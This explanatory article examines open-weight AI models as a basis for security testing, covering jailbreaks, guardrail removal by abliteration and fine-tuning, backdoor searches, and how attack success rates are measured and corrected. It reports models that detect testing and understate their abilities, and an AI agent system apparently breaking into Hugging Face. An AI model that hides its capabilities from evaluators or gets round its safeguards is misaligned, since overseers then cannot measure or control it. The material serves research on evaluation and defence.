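# Jailbreak and security testing as a reason to run open-weight models

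## What open weights and guardrails are, and what testers do to them

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released such models. Most come with guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse when a user asks how to build a weapon. Some people download the weights to test how well the guardrails hold. They try to bypass or remove them, then report their findings to the developer or other researchers. Defenders of open release cite this testing as one reason to publish weights, while critics point out that criminals can download the same files.

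The best open-weight models are capable enough to be worth downloading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence commissioned by the British government, estimated that they trailed the best closed models by less than a year.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, compares weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network produces useful text. To run the trained model, a user needs the weights, the architecture (the plan of how the units connect), and a program that passes text through the network.

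OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The smaller one has 20.9 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. It comes as a 12.8 GiB file and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters in 60.8 GiB and needs a single data-centre processor with 80 GB. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours training the larger model, and nobody who downloads it has to repeat that work. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that another open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, too many for one such processor to hold. Which models a tester can examine therefore depends partly on the tester's budget.

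Once the weights are on the user's disk, the model works without an internet connection and the developer cannot see what anyone asks it. With a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT, the user sends text to the provider's service and receives text back, while the weights stay private. Several arrangements fall in between, including services that let customers train a hosted model further without getting its weights.

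Developers also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a tester finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the repair reaches only the users who install it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can repair it for everybody at once.

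### Why open weights are not open source

People often call these models "open source", but testers usually get less than that term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the release of the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight releases leave out the data and the training code, and some have licences that restrict use.

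*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that weights are a lossy compression of the training data, so nobody can fully reconstruct that data from them. An outsider can show that a model misbehaves and can adjust its weights, but can only guess which training data caused the problem. Programmers who find a bug in open-source software can often trace its cause and send the project a correction. An open-weight model offers no comparable route for outside repairs, so a deep flaw usually goes back to the original developer, much as it would with a hosted product. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma still expect worldwide testing by researchers, developers and enthusiasts to catch problems that a company's own staff miss. But they object to applying the open-source slogan that many eyes make all bugs shallow, because few of the people who can find a flaw can fix its underlying cause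 with the weights alone.

### Two kinds of guardrail

Developers build some guardrails into the weights. After a model's initial training, they train it further on examples and feedback from human raters until it refuses certain requests. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did both with the gpt-oss models, filtering out hazardous biosecurity text in particular.

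Other guardrails are outside the model. Filters check the user's input and the model's output, and can block either. Staff and software watch for patterns of abuse, and the provider can close an account or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls the filters and similar add-ons "scaffolding" and says anyone with the weights can trivially disable them.

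| Guardrail | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Present | Present until someone changes the weights |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Present if the developer filtered | Present, though further training can supply what is missing |
| Input and output filters | The provider runs them | Absent unless the user adds them; the user can switch them off |
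| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans | The provider runs them | None |
| Withdrawal or correction | Reaches every user | Does not reach existing copies |

A downloaded copy keeps only the guardrails the developer trained into it. A test on bare weights therefore measures only those guardrails, while a test on a chatbot also measures the protections around the model. OpenAI warned companies that build on gpt-oss that they may need to add protections to match those around its hosted products. If a company does so, its product is safer than a test of the bare weights would suggest.

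According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few minutes of training on a few dozen examples can undo the current methods for making a model's refusals resist tampering. In research by the institute, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added afterwards. But Casper and colleagues report that a model whose training data had been filtered to remove information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer.

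### Jailbreaks, guardrail removal and security probing

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its guardrails were meant to block. It doesn't change the weights, and it can work on both hosted and downloaded models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a jailbreak of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mindgard, a firm that sells AI security services, reported that the jailbroken model produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons, then generated more harmful material unprompted. The exercise took a week. Mindgard alerted Moonshot and had received no answer when CBS published. The account of the model's behaviour is Mindgard's own, and the firm has a commercial interest in alarming results.

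Guardrail removal changes a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. The press often calls one popular method "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". The change is permanent in that copy of the model, so anyone who receives it needs no jailbreak.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, is another way to remove guardrails, although most people use it for ordinary purposes such as legal drafting or support for a minority language. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe. A company that adapts a model to its own business may therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident, and will not know unless it tests again.

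Changes to the weights can threaten hosted models too. Casper's group notes that several of the published demonstrations used the fine-tuning services that companies sell for their hosted models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for measuring what a model will do once its guardrails are gone, treats such changes as a threat only to open-weight models, which is less accurate. Hosted models still differ, however, because the provider of a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples and shut down the altered model.

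Security probing means testing a model for jailbreaks, guardrail removal, hidden behaviour (such as a response that someone planted during training and that only a certain input triggers) and other weaknesses, in order to report or repair them. In ordinary computer security, it most resembles penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission. A person probing an open-weight model attacks a copy on their own machine, so nobody else's service is at risk and, in practice, nobody has to approve the test beforehand.

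### Testing a model and testing with a model

People arguing about "security research" with open weights regularly conflate two activities. In one, testers test the model itself, as Mindgard did with Kimi. In the other, they use the model to test another system, such as a company network.

The best-documented recent case belongs to the second group. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. CBS News attributes the attack to agents belonging to OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried hosted models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without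 sending attack data or stolen credentials to anyone else. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. The case is strong evidence that defenders benefit from a model under their own control, but it doesn't show whether outsiders should attack a model's guardrails, since Hugging Face was not testing GLM-5.2 and did not report altering it.

Testers sometimes remove a model's guardrails so they can use it as a testing tool. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to such models for simulated attacks and for testing other AI agents. A co-founder says the service lets defenders keep pace with the criminals they imitate. Critics expect buyers to use it for harm, and the company had not yet put robust identity checks in place. Security firms disagree about whether they need a model that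 refuses nothing. Some told reporters that such models help them, while others preferred to fine-tune existing ones.

The same ambiguity appears in the policy debate. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". This could mean vulnerabilities in the models or in software that the models help inspect. The companies' more specific argument, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to "detect, simulate, and respond", is about using models as tools. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied days later about the models themselves. He doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

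### Who does the testing

University researchers and non-profit groups do much of the published work. The survey by Casper and colleagues is the work of researchers at MIT, Stanford and Princeton, the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, Hugging Face, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also runs its own experiments. In April 2026, NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, showed models without guardrails to members of Congress.

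AI laboratories test both their own open models and their rivals'. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of it as a hostile user might, to see how dangerous they could become in biology and hacking. It then compared the biology results with those of other developers' open models, and found that on most tests at least one of them already performed nearly as well. Casper's group knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, so much of the testing is left to outsiders. Commercial testers such as Mindgard and Alice do some of it. Firms that build products on open weights also have a direct reason to test, because their products inherit the model's flaws.

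Hobbyists and independent programmers are the hardest group to classify. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular free tool for removing guardrails, told NPR that AI models are simply tools, and he objected to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable. Other people use his program to test security, but he says his aim is to give everyone models without restrictions, which is neither a crime nor an attempt to report or fix a weakness.

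### The dispute

A tester and an abuser start with the same files and may take the same first steps. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists used Weidmann's tool to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, so that they could warn the public. According to Alice's research, a user on a cybercrime forum recommended the same tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Only intent, and how each handles and publishes the result, can distinguish the tester from the abuser. OpenAI kept its hostile versions of gpt-oss to itself, and Mindgard took its findings to Moonshot, whereas an abuser uses the altered model or passes it on. But outsiders can't see intent, and they learn how someone handles or publishes a result only after that person has the weights. People who favour open release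 accept that uncertainty so that anyone can test without asking permission. Their opponents want somebody to check who the testers are before handing over the weights.

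## What a tester can do with the weights that a hosted model does not allow

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a hosted model, so the case for downloading weights depends on what else they make possible. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort an outsider's access by how much of the system it exposes. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access exposes the weights and everything the model computes with them. Anyone who can run a downloaded model has white-box access, but the download doesn't include what the paper calls outside-the-box information, such as the training data and the developer's own test results.

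### The levels of access

A tester who gets harmful help from a model can show that a jailbreak works from the answers alone. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that many evaluations needed only prompts and replies, though researchers preferred to fine-tune the model beforehand. Such black-box tests also measure a system as its users encounter it, which is one reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an audit. But testers can't show that a model has no jailbreaks just by prompting it, because there are far more possible inputs than anyone could try. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it.

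Output probabilities show how close a model came to a different answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

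Suppose a model gives one particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a one in ten chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate how likely that reply is by passing it through the model once, but must already have the reply in mind. Providers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

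Controlling the whole input helps a tester find out where a refusal comes from. The provider of a hosted model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to the user's message. Someone running a local copy writes all of the input and also sets the rule for picking tokens. If the model refuses a request with the system prompt but answers it without the prompt, the refusal depended on those instructions. A tester who can't see or remove them may mistake such a refusal for a lack of ability. Prompts can also affect scores on ordinary tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

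Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for a particular piece of information in them. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Reading the model's answers would only give the auditor examples in which it seemed not to pander. The auditor would have stronger evidence that the answers did not depend on users' politics if no probe could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal. A security tester can similarly use a probe to investigate whether a model that refuses to discuss a weapon still has the relevant knowledge.

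Testers can also alter the activations while the model runs, to see whether its guardrails still work in states that no typed message would produce. A model that withstands this probably also withstands ordinary attacks, but the evidence Casper's group cites for that comes from image-recognition systems. Probes are imperfect too, and the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about whether methods for interpreting a model's internals would ever be reliable enough for routine safety tests.

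A gradient measures how much a chosen score of the output would change if someone slightly altered each weight or each part of the input. Gradients help testers find a model's worst-case behaviour because they indicate which changes would bring the model closer to failing, so a program can search for jailbreaks systematically. A tester who sees only the model's answers has to guess, read the reply and guess again. Gradient-based searches find inputs that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Gradients help less with text than with images, because a program can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a token outright. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attacks written by people remain among the most effective against language models, and recommend using them alongside gradient-based attacks because the two expose different failures.

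They also report that several of the strongest attacks on the hosted models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searching for attacks on an open model and then trying them on the hosted ones. Open weights therefore also help both outside testers and attackers find weaknesses in closed products.

Fine-tuning shows what a model could do after someone retrains it. The other tests examine the model as its developer left it, or alter it only while it runs, so they can't show how little retraining it would take to undo its refusals. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, recommends that testers deliberately retrain open-weight models for harm before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and may understate what they can do, which gives testers another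 reason not to rely on the models' answers.

### Searching for planted behaviour

A model downloaded from an unknown developer may contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that only a certain input triggers. Asking the model questions is a poor way to find one. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10¹⁵ sequences, so a million clean answers would rule out almost none of them.

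Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors. They consider attacks on activations more suitable, because some failures are easier to provoke by altering activations than by finding the right prompt. Charnock and colleagues reach the same view in 2026, citing two 2025 studies, by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues, as evidence that attacks on a model's internals and weights can reveal dangerous capabilities or behaviour that question-and-answer testing missed. The Casper and Charnock papers mainly review other people's experiments. Their evidence supports the claim that a tester with the weights is more likely to find a backdoor, but it doesn't show that a thorough search would find every one. The missing training data would also help, since an auditor could search it for poisoned examples.

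A slant that appears in ordinary conversation is easier to detect. In 2025 CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test required only questions and answers, but it did not establish whether anyone had trained the models to do this or the slant came from their data.

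### Practical reasons for running a copy

Testers often want the weights even when they plan only to ask questions. For example, to assess GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than use Z.ai's service or another company that hosts the model. It then tried 31 published attacks meant to hijack an AI agent through emails, calendar entries and documents, and 30 published jailbreaks on malicious hacking requests. CAISI wanted a copy under its own control, but made little use of the deeper access described above. The security and safeguard tests all judged the model by what it wrote or did, and CAISI did not remove the model's refusals. It described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI also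 ran local weights for its 2025 tests of DeepSeek.

A local copy of a model stays the same, whereas the provider of a hosted model can update it halfway through a study or withdraw it afterwards, so another team may be unable to repeat the test. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that older models often become unavailable after newer ones appear. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks providers for clear and stable versions, as Bucknall and Trager did in 2023.

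Two teams testing the same weights can still get different results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version. It also checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. To reproduce CAISI's results, another team would need to copy those choices, along with the prompts and settings.

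A local copy also lets the tester see what the model does without the provider's filters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Such refusals are a good sign for the product's guardrails, but they leave its abilities unmeasured. A tester using a hosted model may also be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. If a filter blocked it, the test doesn't show whether the model would be safe without one.

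Testers who run a model on their own machine face no provider limit on how many requests they can send in a given time. Hosted services usually set such a limit, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it can leave evaluators with too few results for a statistically sound conclusion. Local testers also don't risk an account suspension, which a hosted provider can impose on anyone who repeatedly asks for harmful material, whatever their purpose.

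Confidentiality matters because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass them without fixing the flaw. CAISI writes some of its own tests and keeps them private. It ran GLM-5.2 itself, which kept those questions from Z.ai. It had less protection when testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which it reached through cloud services.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, suggests why it is useful to test a model on questions it hasn't seen. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On a set that included non-public benchmarks, CAISI (2026) found it comparable to an American model released eight months earlier. Familiarity with the published questions may explain some of the difference, but the two sets also tested different skills.

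Saving money is a fairly weak reason to test with open weights. Providers charge by the token for hosted models, and an automated search for jailbreaks can take many attempts. But DeepSeek's listed price for V4 Pro was $3.48 per million output tokens, so 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $174, plus the charge for the prompts. Renting processors to run the model oneself might not be any cheaper. The saving is clearer with a small model on a computer the tester already owns, where extra trials take only time and electricity.

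### Whether providers could offer the same access remotely

A provider could, in principle, let outsiders do nearly all of this without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors send programs to the provider's servers to run on the model. By their account, this would allow every technique that full white-box access allows except copying the parameters. They also suggest giving auditors a mock model for developing tests, which the provider would then run on the real model. Auditors could also work at the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.

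Providers have built only part of this:

- They routinely sell access to answers, and their programming interfaces usually let customers write a system prompt of their own, though not remove whatever the provider adds.
- Some have returned output probabilities, but Bucknall and Trager were still asking in 2023 for fuller access to the scores behind them.
- OpenAI has sold fine-tuning for hosted models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Customers could supply training examples, but that is narrower than the freedom to design the training method, which Charnock and colleagues class as white-box access.
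- Activations and gradients have mostly stayed out of reach. In 2024 Casper and colleagues wrote that publicly known voluntary audits of leading closed models had involved only black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock's group found that developers still often restricted evaluators to black-box access.

Developers sometimes give selected testers more access than other users get. CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters switched off but their trained refusals still in place. Such access removes one of the main practical reasons for wanting weights, but only for testers the developer agrees to help. The developer also decides how long the access lasts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators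 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, according to Charnock's group.

Some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the provider would have to screen auditors' requests, and it might refuse a test for commercial reasons while citing security. Casper and colleagues call the design of a suitable interface an open research problem. Charnock's group is optimistic that safeguards from other industries can deal with most of the risks, but says the privacy tools needed for deeper access are still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale. Some of the researchers behind the 2024 paper worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and would gain from wider access. Still, the proposals are detailed enough to show that deep testing is possible in principle without publishing the weights to everyone. For now, though, an outsider who needs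 gradients will usually have to use an open-weight model.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI explain that the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. They had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so their estimate was less certain than those for the other models. UK AISI planned to test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were public.

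### What a local copy cannot tell a tester

A downloaded copy lacks the provider's filters and monitoring, so testing it reveals little about the hosted product. CAISI warns that tests of GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own interface could give different results, especially on safeguards. This matters when newspapers compare an open model with a closed one, because CAISI ran its safeguard tests on the American closed models with their public filters on, and on GLM-5.2 with none added. The comparison is fair for users who would run GLM-5.2 themselves, but it doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

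The largest models also need hardware that many academics don't have. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters take up about 744 GB, so a tester would need at least ten processors with 80 GB each just to hold them. Fine-tuning all the weights takes considerably more memory. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that the computing power and skill needed to run and retrain such models limit misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion. The same requirements limit who can check the models, which weakens the framework's other claim that open release broadens the pool of evaluators. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends that companies give academics controlled access to industry models. For a university laboratory with few processors, a good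 remote service could be more useful than weights it cannot run.

Such a laboratory can still do white-box work on smaller models, including gpt-oss-120b. But some behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, and researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped projects on it because they could not get access to a suitable model. Tests on a small model may find flaws that a large one does not have and miss others that it does.

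## How guardrail tests are scored and what they have found

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a model gives harmful help. The rate depends on which requests they choose, what they do to the model, how many times they try and who marks the answers. Two careful teams can therefore publish very different rates for the same weights.

### The parts of a test

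A test starts with a list of harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic scoring, used 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400. Anyone can repeat a test that uses a public set, but developers can also prepare for it. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study for Cisco, took its single-message prompts from a private database, so outsiders can't check whether the prompts were fair.

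The tester then puts the requests to the unmodified model as a baseline, to measure how much the attack changed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored the harmfulness of open-weight models from 0 to 1 before and after altering them. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any alteration and 0.90 at worst afterward, so most of the weakness was there before the model was altered.

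Next, the tester repeats the requests under the test condition. The report should state whether that condition requires only ordinary messages or control over the whole input, the activations or the weights. We may learn little about a hosted model from a result that required changing the weights. Counter-terrorism researchers have examined model copies with their refusals removed, for instance in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026).

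Most teams use another language model to judge the answers, because few can afford to have people read them all. Cisco's team, for example, got more than 8,000 answers by sending 1,024 single messages to each of eight models. Teams also have to decide what counts as harmful. The people who marked answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. Counting only full compliance would have produced a lower rate of harmful answers.

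Testers who alter a model also need to measure its general ability, because a damaged model may agree to every request but write nonsense. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings purely to maximise harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Its harmfulness score made it look dangerous, but it had lost much of the ability that would make it useful to a criminal.

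### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Take an invented example. A tester sends a model 500 harmful requests, and the judge flags 60 of the answers as harmful, a raw rate of 12%. People have already checked this judge on other answers. It catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If *r* is the true share of harmful answers, the share that the judge flags should be:

0.90 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

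Setting this equal to 0.12 and solving for *r* gives:

r = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.082

The corrected rate is about 8.2%, or roughly 41 harmful answers. The judge flagged 37 of them, but it also flagged 23 of the 459 harmless answers, so more than a third of its flags were wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, along with reporting the uncertainty. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. With 500 answers, the 95% interval is about 9.2% to 14.8% for the raw rate and about 4.9% to 11.6% after correction. The corrected interval treats the judge's error rates as exact, but testers have to estimate them from a sample that people have labeled. If that sample contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the paper's formula would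 widen the interval to about 1.2% to 13.5%.

With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when the true rate is above that. A model that never gave harmful help would appear to do so 5% of the time, and one that gave it 90% of the time would appear to do so 81.5% of the time. Uncorrected figures therefore tend to understate the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one.

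The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates during the test as it did when people checked it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt this. It collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, and compared them with the verdicts of four commonly used judges. Attacks often distort a model's writing, and on such answers the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. If a judge flags harmless answers as often as harmful ones, the correction requires dividing by zero and can't be made.

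That result is less damning than it sounds, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. The four judges were therefore not tested on plain refusals, which make up most of a model's replies and are presumably the easiest to mark. The paper's correction is also one-sided, because it multiplies each reported rate by the share of flags that proved right. This can lower the rate but can't add back harmful answers that the first judge missed.

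*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied automatic judges of AI agents that handle transactions, and estimated that the judges caught only around a fifth of one kind of defect. If such a judge made no false alarms and flagged 10% of cases, the true defect rate would be about 50%. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, but without separate human marking, that result set no upper limit on the true rate. A guardrail test that reports almost no harmful answers has the same weakness if nobody has measured how many its judge misses.

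### Counting the attempts

Testing each request only once may understate the risk from a user who keeps trying. If a model gives harmful help on 2% of tries, the chance that it refuses 50 times in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 64%.

This arithmetic assumes that each try is independent and that every request has the same 2% chance of being answered. If the model always answers 2% of the requests and never answers the others, the rate will still be 2% after 50 tries. A single average can't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to repeat the requests and report the number of attempts and how the successes were spread across requests.

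Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless answers, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false alarms accounted for a disproportionate share of the measured successes of one attack, which tried each request up to 10,000 times. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before concluding that an attack worked. Having a person read the flagged answers would also help.

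The non-profit FAR.AI instead estimates how much it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that this cost varied more than a hundredfold. It found no jailbreak that worked across requests on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate with no stated number of attempts, but the estimate depends on the testers' skill, since a better attacker might find a jailbreak for less.

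### Results from altering the model

TamperBench, a project led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, is a test that requires access to a model's internals. The main experiment covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Other researchers had made five of these by hardening the same Llama model against attack. The team applied nine kinds of alteration. Two imitated ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material, six changed the weights with harmful intent, and one disturbed the activations while the model ran.

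The researchers tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and alteration. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's exam score by no more than a tenth. The published scores estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, and a first attempt would often achieve less. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. The average is not an attack success rate, so a model that averages 0.8 has not necessarily complied with 80% of the requests.

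All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one alteration. The worst scores among the unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective alteration produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, so testing with it alone would have understated the danger for the other seven. Disturbing the activations had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models.

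Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened the guardrails. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score was 0.35 after this fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the harmful alterations. This supports the earlier evidence that a company can weaken a model's refusals while adapting it for ordinary work.

Small models are affordable to test, but they may not behave like the large ones people worry about most. Hossain and colleagues ran a preliminary check on two larger models, using fewer settings and only one or two alterations. After the same harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. Greater size did not protect these two models, though both are far smaller than GLM-5.2.

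The University of Waterloo's press statement about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls all 21 models "leading", which overstates the standing of some of them. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says in the statement that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, and that open weights remain essential to research and accountability. The study did not compare open models with hosted ones. It looked only at refusals and left out models that lack dangerous knowledge because their developers filtered the training data.

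The results support the earlier argument for letting testers alter a model. But researchers would probably learn little from repeating the test on another model with ordinary refusals, because the 21 results are so alike. The benchmark seems more useful for checking whether a proposed defence works.

### Results from conversation alone

The Cisco study tested eight open-weight models, but its procedure needed only messages and replies, so the testers could have run it on a hosted model too. In the first part, they sent each model 1,024 separate prompts with no follow-up. In the second, an attacking program held conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns and adapted its messages to the model's replies. It pursued 96 harmful aims with five strategies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages and also judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

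| Model | Success with a single message | Success over a conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

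The average rose from 13.11% for single messages to 64.21% for conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as between two and ten times, but the range in their own figures is about 1.7 to 8.5 times. They attribute the increase to the models' inability to keep up their defences over a long exchange.

Longer conversations also give the attacker more chances. If each message had an independent 13.11% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 50% of five-message conversations and about 75% of ten-message ones. The reported average lies between these figures. This comparison is rough because messages in a conversation are not independent and the two parts of the study used different prompts. Still, it shows that the experiment can't separate a weakness in long conversations from the effect of more attempts. The researchers left testing the single prompts repeatedly to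 future work.

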